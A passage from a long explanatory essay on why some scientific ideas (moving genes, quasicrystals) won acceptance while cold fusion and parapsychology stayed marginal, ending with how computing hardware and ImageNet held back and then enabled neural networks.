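The historian Nathaniel Comfort found in *The Real Point is Control* that much of this is a myth. Geneticists who worked on maize or bacteria immediately accepted that genes could move. Maize geneticists confirmed it repeatedly in the early 1950s, and by the end of the decade they regarded it as a classic discovery. But they doubted a larger theory that McClintock cared about more, that movable elements were a control system that switched genes on and off in the right order as an organism developed. The best objection was that the elements seemed to move haphazardly, whereas development is orderly.

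In 1961 the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod described how bacteria switch genes on and off without moving them. McClintock quickly published a comparison of their system with hers in maize, and for a while used their terms for her own elements, as Comfort (2001) notes in *From controlling elements to transposons*. But it was their model that became the textbook one. The Nobel committee honored her for discovering that genes can move, which her closest colleagues had never much disputed.

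The story of delay is still partly true. The National Academy of Sciences' *Barbara McClintock* (2024) says it took decades for scientists to appreciate how general and important her discovery was. Many biologists could regard moving genes as peculiar to maize until other researchers found them in bacteria and animals. But McClintock was never an outsider. She was already a leading geneticist by the early 1950s, as the Lasker Foundation's *Barbara McClintock* points out, and her Carnegie post let her work without applying for grants. Comfort also thinks she helped create the myth, according to a 2002 American Scientist review of his biography of her.

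### Shechtman's forbidden crystal

In April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist on leave at the US National Bureau of Standards, fired a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminum and manganese. The electrons formed sharp bright spots, which normally means the atoms are arranged as in a crystal. But the spots lay in rings of ten, and the pattern looked the same after a tenth of a turn.

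A theorem ruled out crystals with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms repeat at regular intervals, like tiles on a floor. Turning a repeating pattern through an angle θ can leave it unchanged only if 2 cos θ is a whole number. In a flat pattern, every repeat can be reached by combining two basic steps, and the turn must carry each step onto a whole-number combination of the two. The matrix that describes the turn in terms of these steps therefore contains only whole numbers, and its diagonal entries add up to 2 cos θ. Half, third, quarter and sixth turns pass this test. A tenth of a turn, or 36 degrees, fails because 2 cos 36° is about 1.62.

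Linus Pauling, a founder of modern structural chemistry and winner of two Nobel Prizes, became the best-known opponent. He argued that Shechtman had seen twinning, a common effect in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and can imitate a forbidden symmetry. Twinning was the right thing to suspect, and Shechtman had suspected it himself, but he had found no twins when he examined very small areas of the alloy.

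The theorem was correct, but it applies only to repeating patterns, and people had taken it to cover more than that, as they had with the theorems about perceptrons. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose had found sets of tiles that cover a floor in an orderly pattern that never repeats. Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt had been working on a three-dimensional version, and they published it within weeks of Shechtman's first paper in late 1984, calling such solids quasicrystals.

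By Shechtman's account, the head of his research group told him to reread a textbook and then asked him to leave the group. He joined another group and later returned to his job at the Technion in Israel, so he kept his career despite the embarrassment and delay. A journal rejected an early version of his paper, but many laboratories took up the work once it was published. Most of the remaining doubters were crystallographers who trusted X-rays more than electron microscopes, and the early samples were too small for X-rays. By 1987 researchers in Japan and France had grown larger and more stable quasicrystals, and X-rays showed the same forbidden symmetry. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992. Pauling, who died in 1994, never accepted quasicrystals. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

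### What settled each dispute

Only Marshall came close to having no research money, and a hospital paid his costs until the grants arrived. Wegener, McClintock and Shechtman all had salaries but faced disbelief. In McClintock's case, the disbelief was mainly about a theory that has not held up. Continental drift was neglected in a different sense, because hardly anyone in North America worked on it for two decades.

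The critics had a sound point in all four disputes, at least at first. For ulcers and quasicrystals, their objections also helped to identify the evidence that would change minds. Critics who said that bismuth might be healing the ulcers could be answered by a trial without it, and crystallographers who distrusted electron microscopes could be answered by growing crystals large enough for X-rays. Critics of continental drift asked for a force that could move continents, but eventually accepted a record of movement instead. Acceptance didn't depend on the skeptics dying in any of the four cases, although Jeffreys never accepted continental drift and Pauling never accepted quasicrystals.

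| | Continental drift | Bacteria and ulcers | Moving genes | Quasicrystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Continents move sideways over time | *H. pylori* causes most ulcers | Some genetic elements change position, and they control development | A solid can be orderly without repeating |
| **Best objection** | No known force was strong enough | Acid drugs healed ulcers, and the bacteria might be harmless | The movement looked haphazard, so it could not control development | Twinned ordinary crystals can look the same |
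| **Money or posts lost** | None; Wegener had a secure post | Marshall's contract, then two years without a grant | None; McClintock had a secure post | Shechtman's place in a research group, but not his career |
| **Years until acceptance** | About 55 (1912 to the late 1960s) | About 10 (1984–1994) | Almost none among maize geneticists; about 30 for its wider importance; the control theory failed | About 5 (1982–1987) |
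| **What settled it** | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor | Trials in which antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning | Repeated confirmation in maize, then discovery in other organisms | X-ray images of larger crystals |

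## Why have cold fusion and parapsychology stayed marginal?

Cold fusion and parapsychology have both attracted accomplished scientists and serious money, and both have undergone several careful tests. After decades, neither has an experiment that skeptics can reliably replicate. Most claimed effects have shrunk or disappeared as experimenters ruled out more sources of error. Recent physics experiments suggest that metals affect fusion in surprising ways, but they do not support the claim that made cold fusion famous.

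### The 1989 claim and its best defense

On March 23, 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had run a current between platinum and palladium electrodes in heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. The current splits the water, and the palladium absorbs the deuterium. Fleischmann and Pons said that some of their cells gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, so deuterium nuclei had to be fusing inside the metal.

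Messinger, Metzler and Price make the best recent case for them in *Gatekeeping* (2026). Two of the three work on a government-funded project in the field, and they admit that their history is "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased. They point out that Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists and had studied palladium and deuterium for decades. He and Pons published few details, so laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment in 1989 had to guess how to prepare the palladium. The pair said that only 10 to 20 percent of their palladium electrodes produced heat, yet a famous failed replication at MIT tested only one electrode.

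Later experiments seemed to explain the failures. By 1993 American and Japanese groups were reporting that heat appeared only when the palladium held at least 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms, a ratio that is hard to achieve. In 1996 a team led by Georges Lonchampt, which had set out to copy the original apparatus exactly, reported up to 5 percent more heat than expected below 70°C and up to 150 percent more at the boiling point.

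Messinger and colleagues also argue that a cheap, clean source of energy would be so valuable that wrongly dismissing it would be a disaster, so critics needed convincing evidence that nothing was there. They admire Julian Schwinger, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who looked for a mechanism without deciding whether Fleischmann and Pons were right. Reviewers at a leading physics journal faulted his first paper on it for not proving its assumptions, although he was only pursuing the idea and had not accepted it. The journal rejected the paper, and he resigned from the American Physical Society over what he called the reviewers' "contempt".

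### Where were the neutrons?

The US Energy Department convened a panel in April 1989 to assess the claims. Its report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), explains why most physicists were skeptical from the start. Deuterium nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and they have to come within about a hundred-thousandth of a nanometer to fuse. In palladium they stay at least 0.17 nanometers apart, farther than the 0.074 nanometers between them in ordinary deuterium gas. Quantum mechanics lets nuclei cross such a gap, but very rarely. The panel calculated that deuterium gas with the mass of the Sun would produce about one fusion a year.

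Fusion at room temperature is possible by another route. A muon, a particle 207 times as heavy as an electron, can take an electron's place in a molecule and pull two nuclei close enough to fuse. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving research program on exotic atoms like these. Muon fusion won't supply energy, because making the muons takes more energy than the fusion releases.

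The larger problem for Fleischmann and Pons was what fusion leaves behind. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, one of three things happens.

| Products | How often | Energy released |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | About half the time | 3.27 MeV |
| Tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) and a proton | About half the time | 4.03 MeV |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | About once in 10 million | 23.85 MeV |

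One watt is about 6.2 trillion MeV (million electron volts) per second. The average fusion releases 3.65 MeV, so a watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions every second. Half of them emit a neutron, for a total of roughly 850 billion neutrons a second. Someone standing a meter from an unshielded source that strong would exceed a radiation worker's yearly limit in under a minute and could receive a fatal dose within a working day.

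Ordinary fusion producing as much heat as Fleischmann and Pons claimed would have released a lethal dose of neutrons, but both men were in good health. They reported a billion times too few neutrons to account for the heat, and even that report was mistaken. They had inferred the neutrons from a peak in their gamma-ray readings, which a group at MIT noticed was narrower than the type of detector they had used could produce. Other scientists at the University of Utah then monitored several cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours and found no neutrons above the natural background.

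Defenders replied that fusion inside a metal might nearly always produce helium-4, with the metal absorbing the energy as vibrations instead of a gamma ray carrying it away. This reaction, normally the rarest of the three, would have to become more than ten trillion times as likely relative to the others. The panel knew of no way for a metal to do this, since the outcome depends on events inside the nucleus, on a scale about 10,000 times smaller than an atom. It also treated fusion at room temperature and the different products as two separate surprising claims, each of which needed its own evidence.

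Helium should at least have built up in the electrodes. By late 1989 several laboratories had looked for it and reported none. When defenders presented their evidence again in 2004, they reported helium in 5 of 16 cells that had produced excess heat, but the amounts were so close to the background level that the helium could have leaked in from the air. In the late 1920s two German scientists, Paneth and Peters, had reported that palladium was turning hydrogen into helium, but they later acknowledged that their helium had come from the air.

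### How to measure heat that isn't there

If the heat did not come from fusion, it might have been real heat from another source, or an error. Most early experiments used open cells, which let the deuterium and oxygen escape as gas. The gas carries energy away, so the experimenter has to subtract 1.53 volts times the current from the electrical input power.

A cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp receives 5 watts. If all the gas it produces escapes, the gas carries away 1.53 watts and leaves 3.47 watts to warm the cell. If a third of the gas recombines into water before it can escape, it returns about half a watt to the cell. An experimenter who assumes that none recombined will record this as unexplained heat equal to 10 percent of the input. In most positive experiments, the excess was smaller than the allowance for escaping gas, so this error could have produced it. Closed cells avoid the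 problem by recombining all the gas on purpose, and most groups that used them found no excess.

Among the groups with published or submitted results, the panel counted 5 that had found excess heat and 13 that had not. Of the 5, only Fleischmann and Pons were listed without a control, such as a cell filled with ordinary water. Panel members visited several laboratories but never saw a cell that was supposed to be producing excess heat at the time.

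Defenders make a fair point about MIT's single electrode, but it doesn't save the claim, because other laboratories ran many more cells without success. Six of the 13 unsuccessful groups reported how many cells they had run, and the total was about 50. If even one electrode in ten worked, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be about 1 in 200. The panel also compared the successful and unsuccessful experiments and found no clear difference in metal, current or running time, which counts against the possible reply that the other laboratories prepared their palladium wrongly. Lonchampt's result at the boiling point is hard to trust because water can splash out as droplets without absorbing the heat needed to turn it into steam, and counting those droplets as steam overestimates the heat produced.

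The panel acknowledged that it could not explain some reported bursts of sudden heat by poor calibration, and wrote that some observations were "not yet invalidated". One of its two chairmen, the physicist Norman Ramsey, had threatened to resign unless the panel's report opened with a more cautious preamble. The preamble explains that cold fusion is hard to refute because, if the effect comes and goes for unknown reasons, its supporters can dismiss any failed experiment as one of the times it didn't work.

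Messinger and colleagues ask for convincing evidence that there was no effect, but the preamble shows why nobody could have supplied it. They also argue for funding because the stakes are high, without considering the odds of success. By that reasoning, every proposal for limitless energy would deserve money.

### Two reviews and Google's search

The 1989 panel recommended against special programs or research centers for cold fusion, but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for focused experiments. Utah's government had already opened a National Cold Fusion Institute that August. In January 1991, four outside scientists who had reviewed the Utah work reported evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. The institute closed six months later.

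In 2004 the Energy Department reviewed cold fusion again at the request of researchers in the field (Greco, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, 2021). Nine reviewers assessed a written summary of the best evidence, and nine more spent a day hearing presentations. Messinger and colleagues note that a third of the 18 were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, but only one thought the evidence conclusive, and none recommended a federal program. Reviewers complained that the excess power was only a few percent of the input power, small enough for a calibration error to explain. They also criticized the controls and documentation, much as the 1989 panel had.

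Nearly all the reviewers said that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Some researchers say the agencies still did not award grants, and if so, those researchers had a legitimate grievance.

Google then paid for a more thorough test. Starting in 2015, it spent about $10 million, according to *Google funds cold fusion research*, on roughly a dozen projects involving some 30 researchers at universities and a national laboratory, who kept the work confidential until 2019. Some tried to pack as much deuterium as possible into palladium, others heated metal powders in hydrogen and measured the heat, and others bombarded metal with pulses of deuterium. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Nature, 2019) that they had found no sign of the effect.

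Berlinguette and colleagues left the question open because they had struggled to create the conditions that supporters say are necessary. They wrote that the rejection in 1989 was "perhaps premature" and that continued skepticism was justified. Both statements are reasonable, but a well-equipped team that wanted to find something had spent several years on it without producing a repeatable experiment.

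### Fusion in metal targets, 2025 and 2026

Google's project encouraged other funders. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two projects that ran from 2020 to 2024. ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for risky energy research, announced about $10 million for eight projects in 2023. It told applicants to concentrate on detecting neutrons and other nuclear particles rather than heat, which had been the field's main evidence for thirty years but which physicists did not trust.

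In August 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published a positive result in Nature. *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Chen, Maiwald et al., 2025) describes a small particle accelerator that fires deuterium nuclei at a piece of palladium. Some nuclei lodge in the metal, and later arrivals hit them and fuse. The palladium's other side connects to an electrochemical cell much like the one Fleischmann and Pons used. Switching on the cell pushed more deuterium into the metal, and the fusion rate rose by an average of 15 percent.

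News reports connected the experiment with the 1989 cold fusion claim, and both used palladium, deuterium and electrochemistry. But here the accelerator supplied the energy that brought the nuclei together, and physicists have been producing fusion that way since the 1930s. The electrochemical cell only added deuterium to the target for the beam to hit. The group detected fusion by its neutrons, which is the standard method, and did not claim unexplained heat. Nature Asia's summary puts the output at about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input.

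If anything, the result makes the 1989 claim less plausible. A billionth of a watt of fusion should release several hundred neutrons a second, which good detectors can pick up. Fleischmann and Pons claimed enormously more power, but no one could confirm any neutrons.

A stranger result came from the ARPA-E program in July 2026. Researchers fired deuterium nuclei into thin foils of palladium and titanium at lower and lower energies. Fusion should have nearly stopped, but Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* reports that the rate leveled off at more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for isolated nuclei. That prediction was so close to zero that the measured rate was still far too low to be a source of energy. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) suggests that a better understanding of the effect could someday lead to more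 compact neutron generators for cargo screening and medical imaging.

This result counts against one of the 1989 panel's conclusions, that the known behavior of deuterium in solids gave no reason to think a metal could make fusion more likely. It also supports Messinger and colleagues' claim that critics discarded some interesting science. If the result holds up, cold fusion will meet the weakest grade of vindication, in which a later idea derived from the original succeeds. The result does not support the original claim that fusion in a jar could produce useful heat.

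### The case for psi

Parapsychologists use "psi" to mean claimed abilities such as telepathy and precognition (knowledge of future events). In 2018, the psychologist Etzel Cardeña of Lund University made the strongest recent case for psi in American Psychologist, the main journal of the American Psychological Association. His review covered more than 750 studies, according to The Psychologist. Lund University quotes his conclusion that the evidence is "comparable to that for established phenomena in psychology and other disciplines".

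The case for parapsychology rests on adding up many small effects. One analysis of precognition combined 309 experiments by 62 investigators, with more than 50,000 participants. The average effect was tiny, but chance alone would produce one that consistent only about once in a billion tries. Researchers might have published their successes and not their failures, but the analysts calculated that it would take 46 unpublished studies for every published one to cancel the result.

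This only rules out luck, however overwhelming it sounds. If many experiments share a small flaw, combining them measures the flaw very precisely. The figure of 46 also holds only if the unpublished studies average out to no effect. If researchers were holding back the studies that came out below chance, far fewer would be enough. It matters more whether the effect survives when experimenters remove the flaws.

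### Rhine's cards

Joseph Banks Rhine, a botanist turned psychologist, began testing for psi at Duke University around 1930. He used packs of 25 cards, with five copies each of a star, a circle, a square, a cross and a set of wavy lines. Random guessing should average five right per pack. In a 1934 book, Rhine reported more than 85,000 guesses, with an average of about seven right per pack.

His best-known subject was a student named Hubert Pearce, who tried to identify cards that an assistant was turning over in another building. Pearce got 558 right out of 1,850, when chance would give 370. Luck can't plausibly explain such a score. But nobody was watching Pearce. A later critic, Mark Hansel, pointed out that Pearce could have left his room and looked at the cards, though there is no evidence that he did.

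Rhine's other tests had simpler flaws. In some, the guesser sat across a table from the experimenter and could have seen a reflection or a change of expression. The symbols on some commercially printed packs were visible from the back. W. S. Cox tested 132 people on playing cards at Princeton University in 1936 and found no sign of extrasensory perception in 25,000 guesses. Rhine tightened his procedures in response to criticism, and high scorers like Pearce became very rare. Rhine thought high scorers lost their ability when they grew bored or tense. This could be true, but an observer couldn't distinguish it from their never having had the ability.

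### The ganzfeld experiments

In the 1970s Charles Honorton and others developed a test that they hoped would suit psi better than dull, repetitive card guessing. A "receiver" lies back with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and listens to steady noise through headphones, which creates a uniform field of sensation, or *ganzfeld* in German. In another room, a "sender" concentrates on a picture. The receiver describes whatever comes to mind, then looks at four pictures and picks the one that fits best. By chance alone, the receiver would pick the right picture one time in four on average.

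The early studies did much better than that. In 1985 Honorton analyzed 28 of them and found that receivers had picked the right picture more than a third of the time. Ray Hyman, a psychologist and a skeptic, found weaknesses in nearly all of the same body of work. Some experimenters shuffled their pictures badly. Others could choose afterwards among several ways of scoring a success. In some studies the receiver handled the same print the sender had held, which might have had fingerprints or creases on it.

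The two men then wrote a joint statement. They agreed that selective reporting could not explain all the successes, disagreed about whether psi could, and set out the standards that future experiments would have to meet. Honorton's laboratory built a computer-controlled version of the experiment, and in 329 sessions its receivers were right 32 percent of the time, lower than before but still well above 25 percent.

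Honorton died in 1992, and other laboratories took up the test. Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 later studies in 1999 and found no significant effect. Parapsychologists replied that some of those studies had departed from the standard procedure, and that newer ones had brought the average back up to about 30 percent. The argument has continued this way since. Hyman and Honorton's agreement was a model of how to handle such a dispute, but it worked only while both sides could say in advance which experiments would count.

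### Bem's experiments and the Transparent Psi Project

Daryl Bem was a respected social psychologist at Cornell University who had worked with Honorton. In 2011 he published nine experiments on precognition, with more than 1,000 participants, in one of psychology's leading journals. Most of the experiments reversed the order of events in a familiar type of study. In the first, 100 people saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after they had answered. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 percent of the time. A result that far from 50 percent should happen by chance about once in a hundred experiments.

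The other kinds of picture had no such effect. Bem said he had predicted this, but critics warned that testing several kinds of picture makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who tests five kinds, and counts any result with less than a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance as a success, has a 23 percent chance of at least one success even if there is no real effect. Bem had used the standard methods of his field, so if they could produce evidence for seeing the future, perhaps they could produce evidence for anything.

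In Bem's last two experiments, people had apparently remembered words better if they were going to practice them after the memory test. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues ran seven versions of these experiments with 3,289 people and found no effect (*Correcting the Past*, 2012). Bem and colleagues later combined the results of 90 experiments and still found a small positive effect.

The Transparent Psi Project aimed to settle the question for Bem's first experiment. Believers and skeptics agreed on the procedure before it began, and a journal accepted the plan before seeing any data. After 2,097 people had taken part at nine sites, the rate of correct guesses was 49.87 percent, according to *The Transparent Psi Project (TPP)*. The margin of error ran from 49.1 to 50.6 percent, well below Bem's 53.1. The final paper, *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023), reports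 almost the same rate.

Some of the same researchers have since repeated the experiment with additional controls. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues report in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025) that the effect failed to replicate in the last of their studies. They cite this failure and the lack of any accepted theory as reasons to doubt that the effect is real.

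Cardeña has not changed his mind. In a May interview, Essentia Foundation's *The evidence for the most compelling psi phenomena* (2026), he calls dismissing psi without looking at the data "as unscientific as you can get". But the people who ran these replications collected far more data on Bem's first experiment than Bem had.

### Is psi impossible?

The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock argue in *Why parapsychological claims cannot be true*, their reply to Cardeña, that nobody needs to look at the data. They say that precognition would require an effect to come before its cause, and that telepathy would need a signal that, unlike every known signal, doesn't weaken with distance. If psi conflicts with physics this badly, they reason, any data in its favor must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it.

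An extraordinary claim needs better evidence than an ordinary one. Suppose someone gives precognition odds of one in a million before seeing Bem's first experiment. Even if the result were a hundred times more likely if precognition exists than if it doesn't, the odds would rise only to one in ten thousand.

But "cannot be true" goes too far. A theorem also seemed to rule out Dan Shechtman's crystal, and crystallographers would never have learned that the theorem didn't apply if they had refused to look at his data. Psi conflicts with much more of physics than quasicrystals did, so it deserves a much lower starting probability, but not zero. The experiments also strengthen the case against psi. Someone relying on physics alone can only say that Cardeña's 750 studies must be wrong, whereas the Transparent Psi Project gives a specific reason to doubt one of the best of them.

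Cardeña's comparison with the rest of psychology is accurate, but it supports parapsychology less than he may have intended, because by 2018 the evidence for an average finding in psychology was not very good. Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* notes that when a large project repeated 100 published psychology studies, only 36 percent held up.

### Effects that shrink

In the cases that ended in acceptance, by contrast, the evidence grew stronger with better experiments. The benefit of killing the ulcer bacteria looked even larger in the trial that left out bismuth to answer critics, and quasicrystals became easier to see as the samples improved.

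In cold fusion, Fleischmann and Pons reported excess heat of up to 111 percent in 1989. By 2004 the excess heat under review was a few percent, and the Google-funded teams found none. Early reports of neutrons also failed to hold up. A laboratory at Frascati in Italy announced bursts of neutrons from titanium in April 1989 but could not confirm its own result. In parapsychology, Bem's effect fell from three percentage points above chance to slightly below chance.

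A true effect can also shrink, because early reports tend to come from the luckiest experiments. But it should settle at a stable size, and experimenters should eventually learn how to make it larger. Cold fusion researchers have had more than thirty years to do this, and parapsychologists have been trying since the 1930s. The Japanese company Clean Planet announced a plan in 2021 to develop industrial boilers with a manufacturer, and in 2025 it won a billion yen (about $6.8 million) from Tokyo's government, but no one had released a working prototype reactor when Messinger and colleagues wrote. A gambler who won 53.1 percent of fair, even-money bets would gain about six cents on every dollar staked, but nobody has used psi to earn an income this way.

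A lack of practical progress is, by itself, weaker evidence against a program. Neural networks could do little more in 1980 than in 1965, and Lakatos might have called them a degenerating program too. But nobody doubted that a perceptron could learn to tell left from right, and anyone who built one could watch it happen. Cold fusion and parapsychology have never had even a modest demonstration that worked as reliably.

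### Was either program starved?

Cold fusion was widely tested in 1989, though its defenders often say that it never got a proper chance. The Energy Research Advisory Board estimated that Americans spent "several tens of millions of dollars" on experiments that year alone. Physics Today reported that December that attempts had failed at "hundreds" of places besides the leading laboratories. The National Institutes of Health was spending far less on mRNA research at the time.

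Parapsychology received less money, but it had a laboratory at Duke for three decades and has had private donors since. American military and intelligence agencies spent about $20 million from the 1970s to 1995 on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places, and ended the program after an outside review found that it had never produced useful intelligence. The BIAL Foundation, created by a Portuguese drug company, supports parapsychology and helped pay for the Transparent Psi Project, which gave critics of psi their best evidence.

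Neither program always got a polite hearing. In 1990 an editor at Nature wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended cold fusion sooner. In a 1993 talk at the University of Rome, the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi described new experiments meant to answer the main criticisms. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist in the audience, thought the professors listened politely but took in nothing. The failing was different in psychology, where the journal that published Bem's experiments rejected an early failed replication without review because it did not publish replications.

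Ridicule probably drove away some able people and made it harder for those who stayed to get good criticism. But ridicule doesn't explain why the experiments failed for Google's researchers, who had money and an open mind, or for the believers who helped design the Transparent Psi Project.

### What other fields gained

The search for cold fusion has produced some useful science. According to *Scientists revisit cold case fusion* (2019), the Google-funded work had led to nine peer-reviewed papers by May 2019, some of them on how metals absorb hydrogen. The two recent beam experiments grew out of the same effort. About $10 million is a fair price for that, though a funder interested in hydrogen in metals could have paid for that research directly.

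Parapsychology has arguably contributed more, mainly to psychology's methods. In 1940 Rhine's group combined the results of every card-guessing experiment it could find, which some historians regard as the first modern meta-analysis. Because other scientists distrusted their positive results, parapsychologists took an early interest in unpublished studies and in recording plans before collecting data. Bem's paper later helped persuade other psychologists that their own research had the same problems. Walleczek and colleagues recommend their controls for experiments on weak effects in any field.

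## When does a program fail only because a tool is missing?

Some ideas fail for decades because nobody has built the tool that would show they work. Neural networks, for example, were held back partly by slow computers. The fastest computer of 1970 would have needed more than four centuries to train the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. But supporters of any failing program can blame a missing tool, as cold fusion researchers have done since 1989. This excuse is much more believable if the program's results have improved as its tools have.

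### Premature discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature, or ahead of its time, if no series of simple logical steps connects it to what scientists already accept.

His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 discovery that genes are made of DNA. Avery added DNA from bacteria that grow a protective capsule to a strain that had lost this ability, and some of that strain regained it. Geneticists discussed the result but could do little with it, because chemists thought DNA was a chain of four units repeating in the same order, which, like starch, could not carry a message. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention, and that essayist doubted that the DNA was pure.

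By then the chemist Erwin Chargaff had found that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species, so their order could vary after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters the cell and most of its protein stays outside. Within months, biologists were speculating about a genetic code.

*Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book on the subject, points out that Stent thought it was appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. He quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, who believed that science needs a strong presumption against any evidence that contradicts the accepted view. Polanyi believed this even though other scientists had ridiculed his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, published between 1914 and 1916, and rediscovered it only in the 1950s.

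Stent's definition explains why scientists ignore some claims, but we can't use it to judge which of those claims are right. He applied it to extrasensory perception, and to reports that injecting an animal with tissue extract from a trained one would transfer the trained animal's memories. Both fit the definition as well as Avery's discovery did. Ignoring premature claims, as he advised, can also keep scientists from finding the missing steps. Chargaff supplied one of those steps after Avery's paper led him to study DNA.

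A whole program can also be premature because nobody can demonstrate its claims with the tools of the time, though the claims may fit accepted knowledge well enough. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. mRNA medicines had a similar problem until lipid nanoparticles could carry the molecule into cells.

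### How long would the 2012 network have taken?

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the computation behind the winning network, known as AlexNet, in two ways. One is to count the arithmetic. The network needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process a photograph, and each step is two operations. Training takes about three times as much work as processing alone, because errors also have to travel backward through the network. With 1.2 million photographs and 90 passes through them, the total is

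1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The other way is to multiply the speed of the two processors by the training time, assuming they ran at a third of their top speed. That gives about the same answer.

Dividing 5 × 10¹⁷ by the speed of earlier machines shows how long each would have taken.

| Machine | Operations per second, at best | Training time at that speed |
|---|---|---|
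| CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1970 | 36 million | 440 years |
| NEC SX-3, the fastest of 1990 | About 20 billion | 9 months |
| Good desktop processor of 2005 | About 10 billion | 19 months |
| IBM Blue Gene/L, the fastest of 2005 | About 280 trillion | Half an hour |
| AlexNet's two graphics processors, 2012 | 3.2 trillion | 2 days (in practice, 5 to 6) |

These times are underestimates, because real programs seldom reach a machine's top speed. The CDC 7600 usually managed about 10 million operations a second, which would turn the 440 years into 1,600. The network's 60 million weights would also have needed about a hundred times the machine's memory.

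Nobody could have trained the network in 1970, whatever they spent. Control Data sold about 75 of these computers, and one training run would have taken all of them six years at full speed. By 1990 a single run was possible, but it required exclusive use of the world's best computer for most of a year. Researchers also need many runs to find out what works, and a hundred runs on the SX-3 would have taken nearly 80 years. By 2005 the fastest computer could have done a hundred runs in about two days, so the remaining obstacles were getting access to such a computer, getting the photographs and knowing what to run.

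### What graphics processors and ImageNet added

A graphics processor (GPU) draws video game images by doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of one simple calculation, multiplying signals by weights and adding up the results. An ordinary processor can handle more kinds of instructions, but it works through them more or less in order and wastes time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, another project solved the same task with two such cores and four GPUs, as Sara Hooker describes in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020).

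GPUs were also cheap, because millions of people wanted them for playing games. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* puts the price of the GPU model used to train AlexNet at around $300. A graduate student could therefore buy two for about $600 and have about 160 times the top speed of the SX-3.

ImageNet supplied the training examples, 1.2 million photographs labeled with 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that described the network, reports that earlier collections of labeled images mostly had tens of thousands of pictures. A network with far more weights than its examples can determine tends to memorize them instead of learning anything general. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels on these photographs supply about 12 million bits, compared with about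 170,000 for a collection of 50,000 pictures in ten categories.

Even 12 million bits were too few to train 60 million weights without the network memorizing too much, so the group made more examples by cropping and mirroring the photographs. During training it also switched off a random half of the units in two layers, so that no unit could rely too heavily on the others.

No one could have bought a collection of labeled images like ImageNet in 1990, because it depended on two things that didn't exist yet. The pictures came from the web, and the labels came from people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

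New ideas also reduced the need for faster machines. AlexNet's units output zero if their weighted sum was negative and the sum itself if it was positive. In one test, a smaller network with these units learned six times as fast as one with the older units, whose output levels off smoothly. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reports that by 2019, researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet's accuracy. With 2019 methods, the SX-3 could have reached that accuracy in about a week, though the CDC 7600 would still have needed ten years.

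### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. She thinks neural networks lost out for decades because they didn't suit the hardware and software of the time.

For most of that time, ordinary processors improved so quickly and predictably that specialized chips made little commercial sense. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, by which time a cheaper general-purpose one might have caught up. Several groups did build unusual parallel computers in the 1980s, but Hooker says they designed most of them for programming with logical rules. The company that made the best known of these, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its military funding ran out.

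The software was also better suited to symbolic AI, whose standard languages, LISP and Prolog, handled logical rules well but were cumbersome for neural networks. Most people who worked on networks therefore had to write in lower-level languages.

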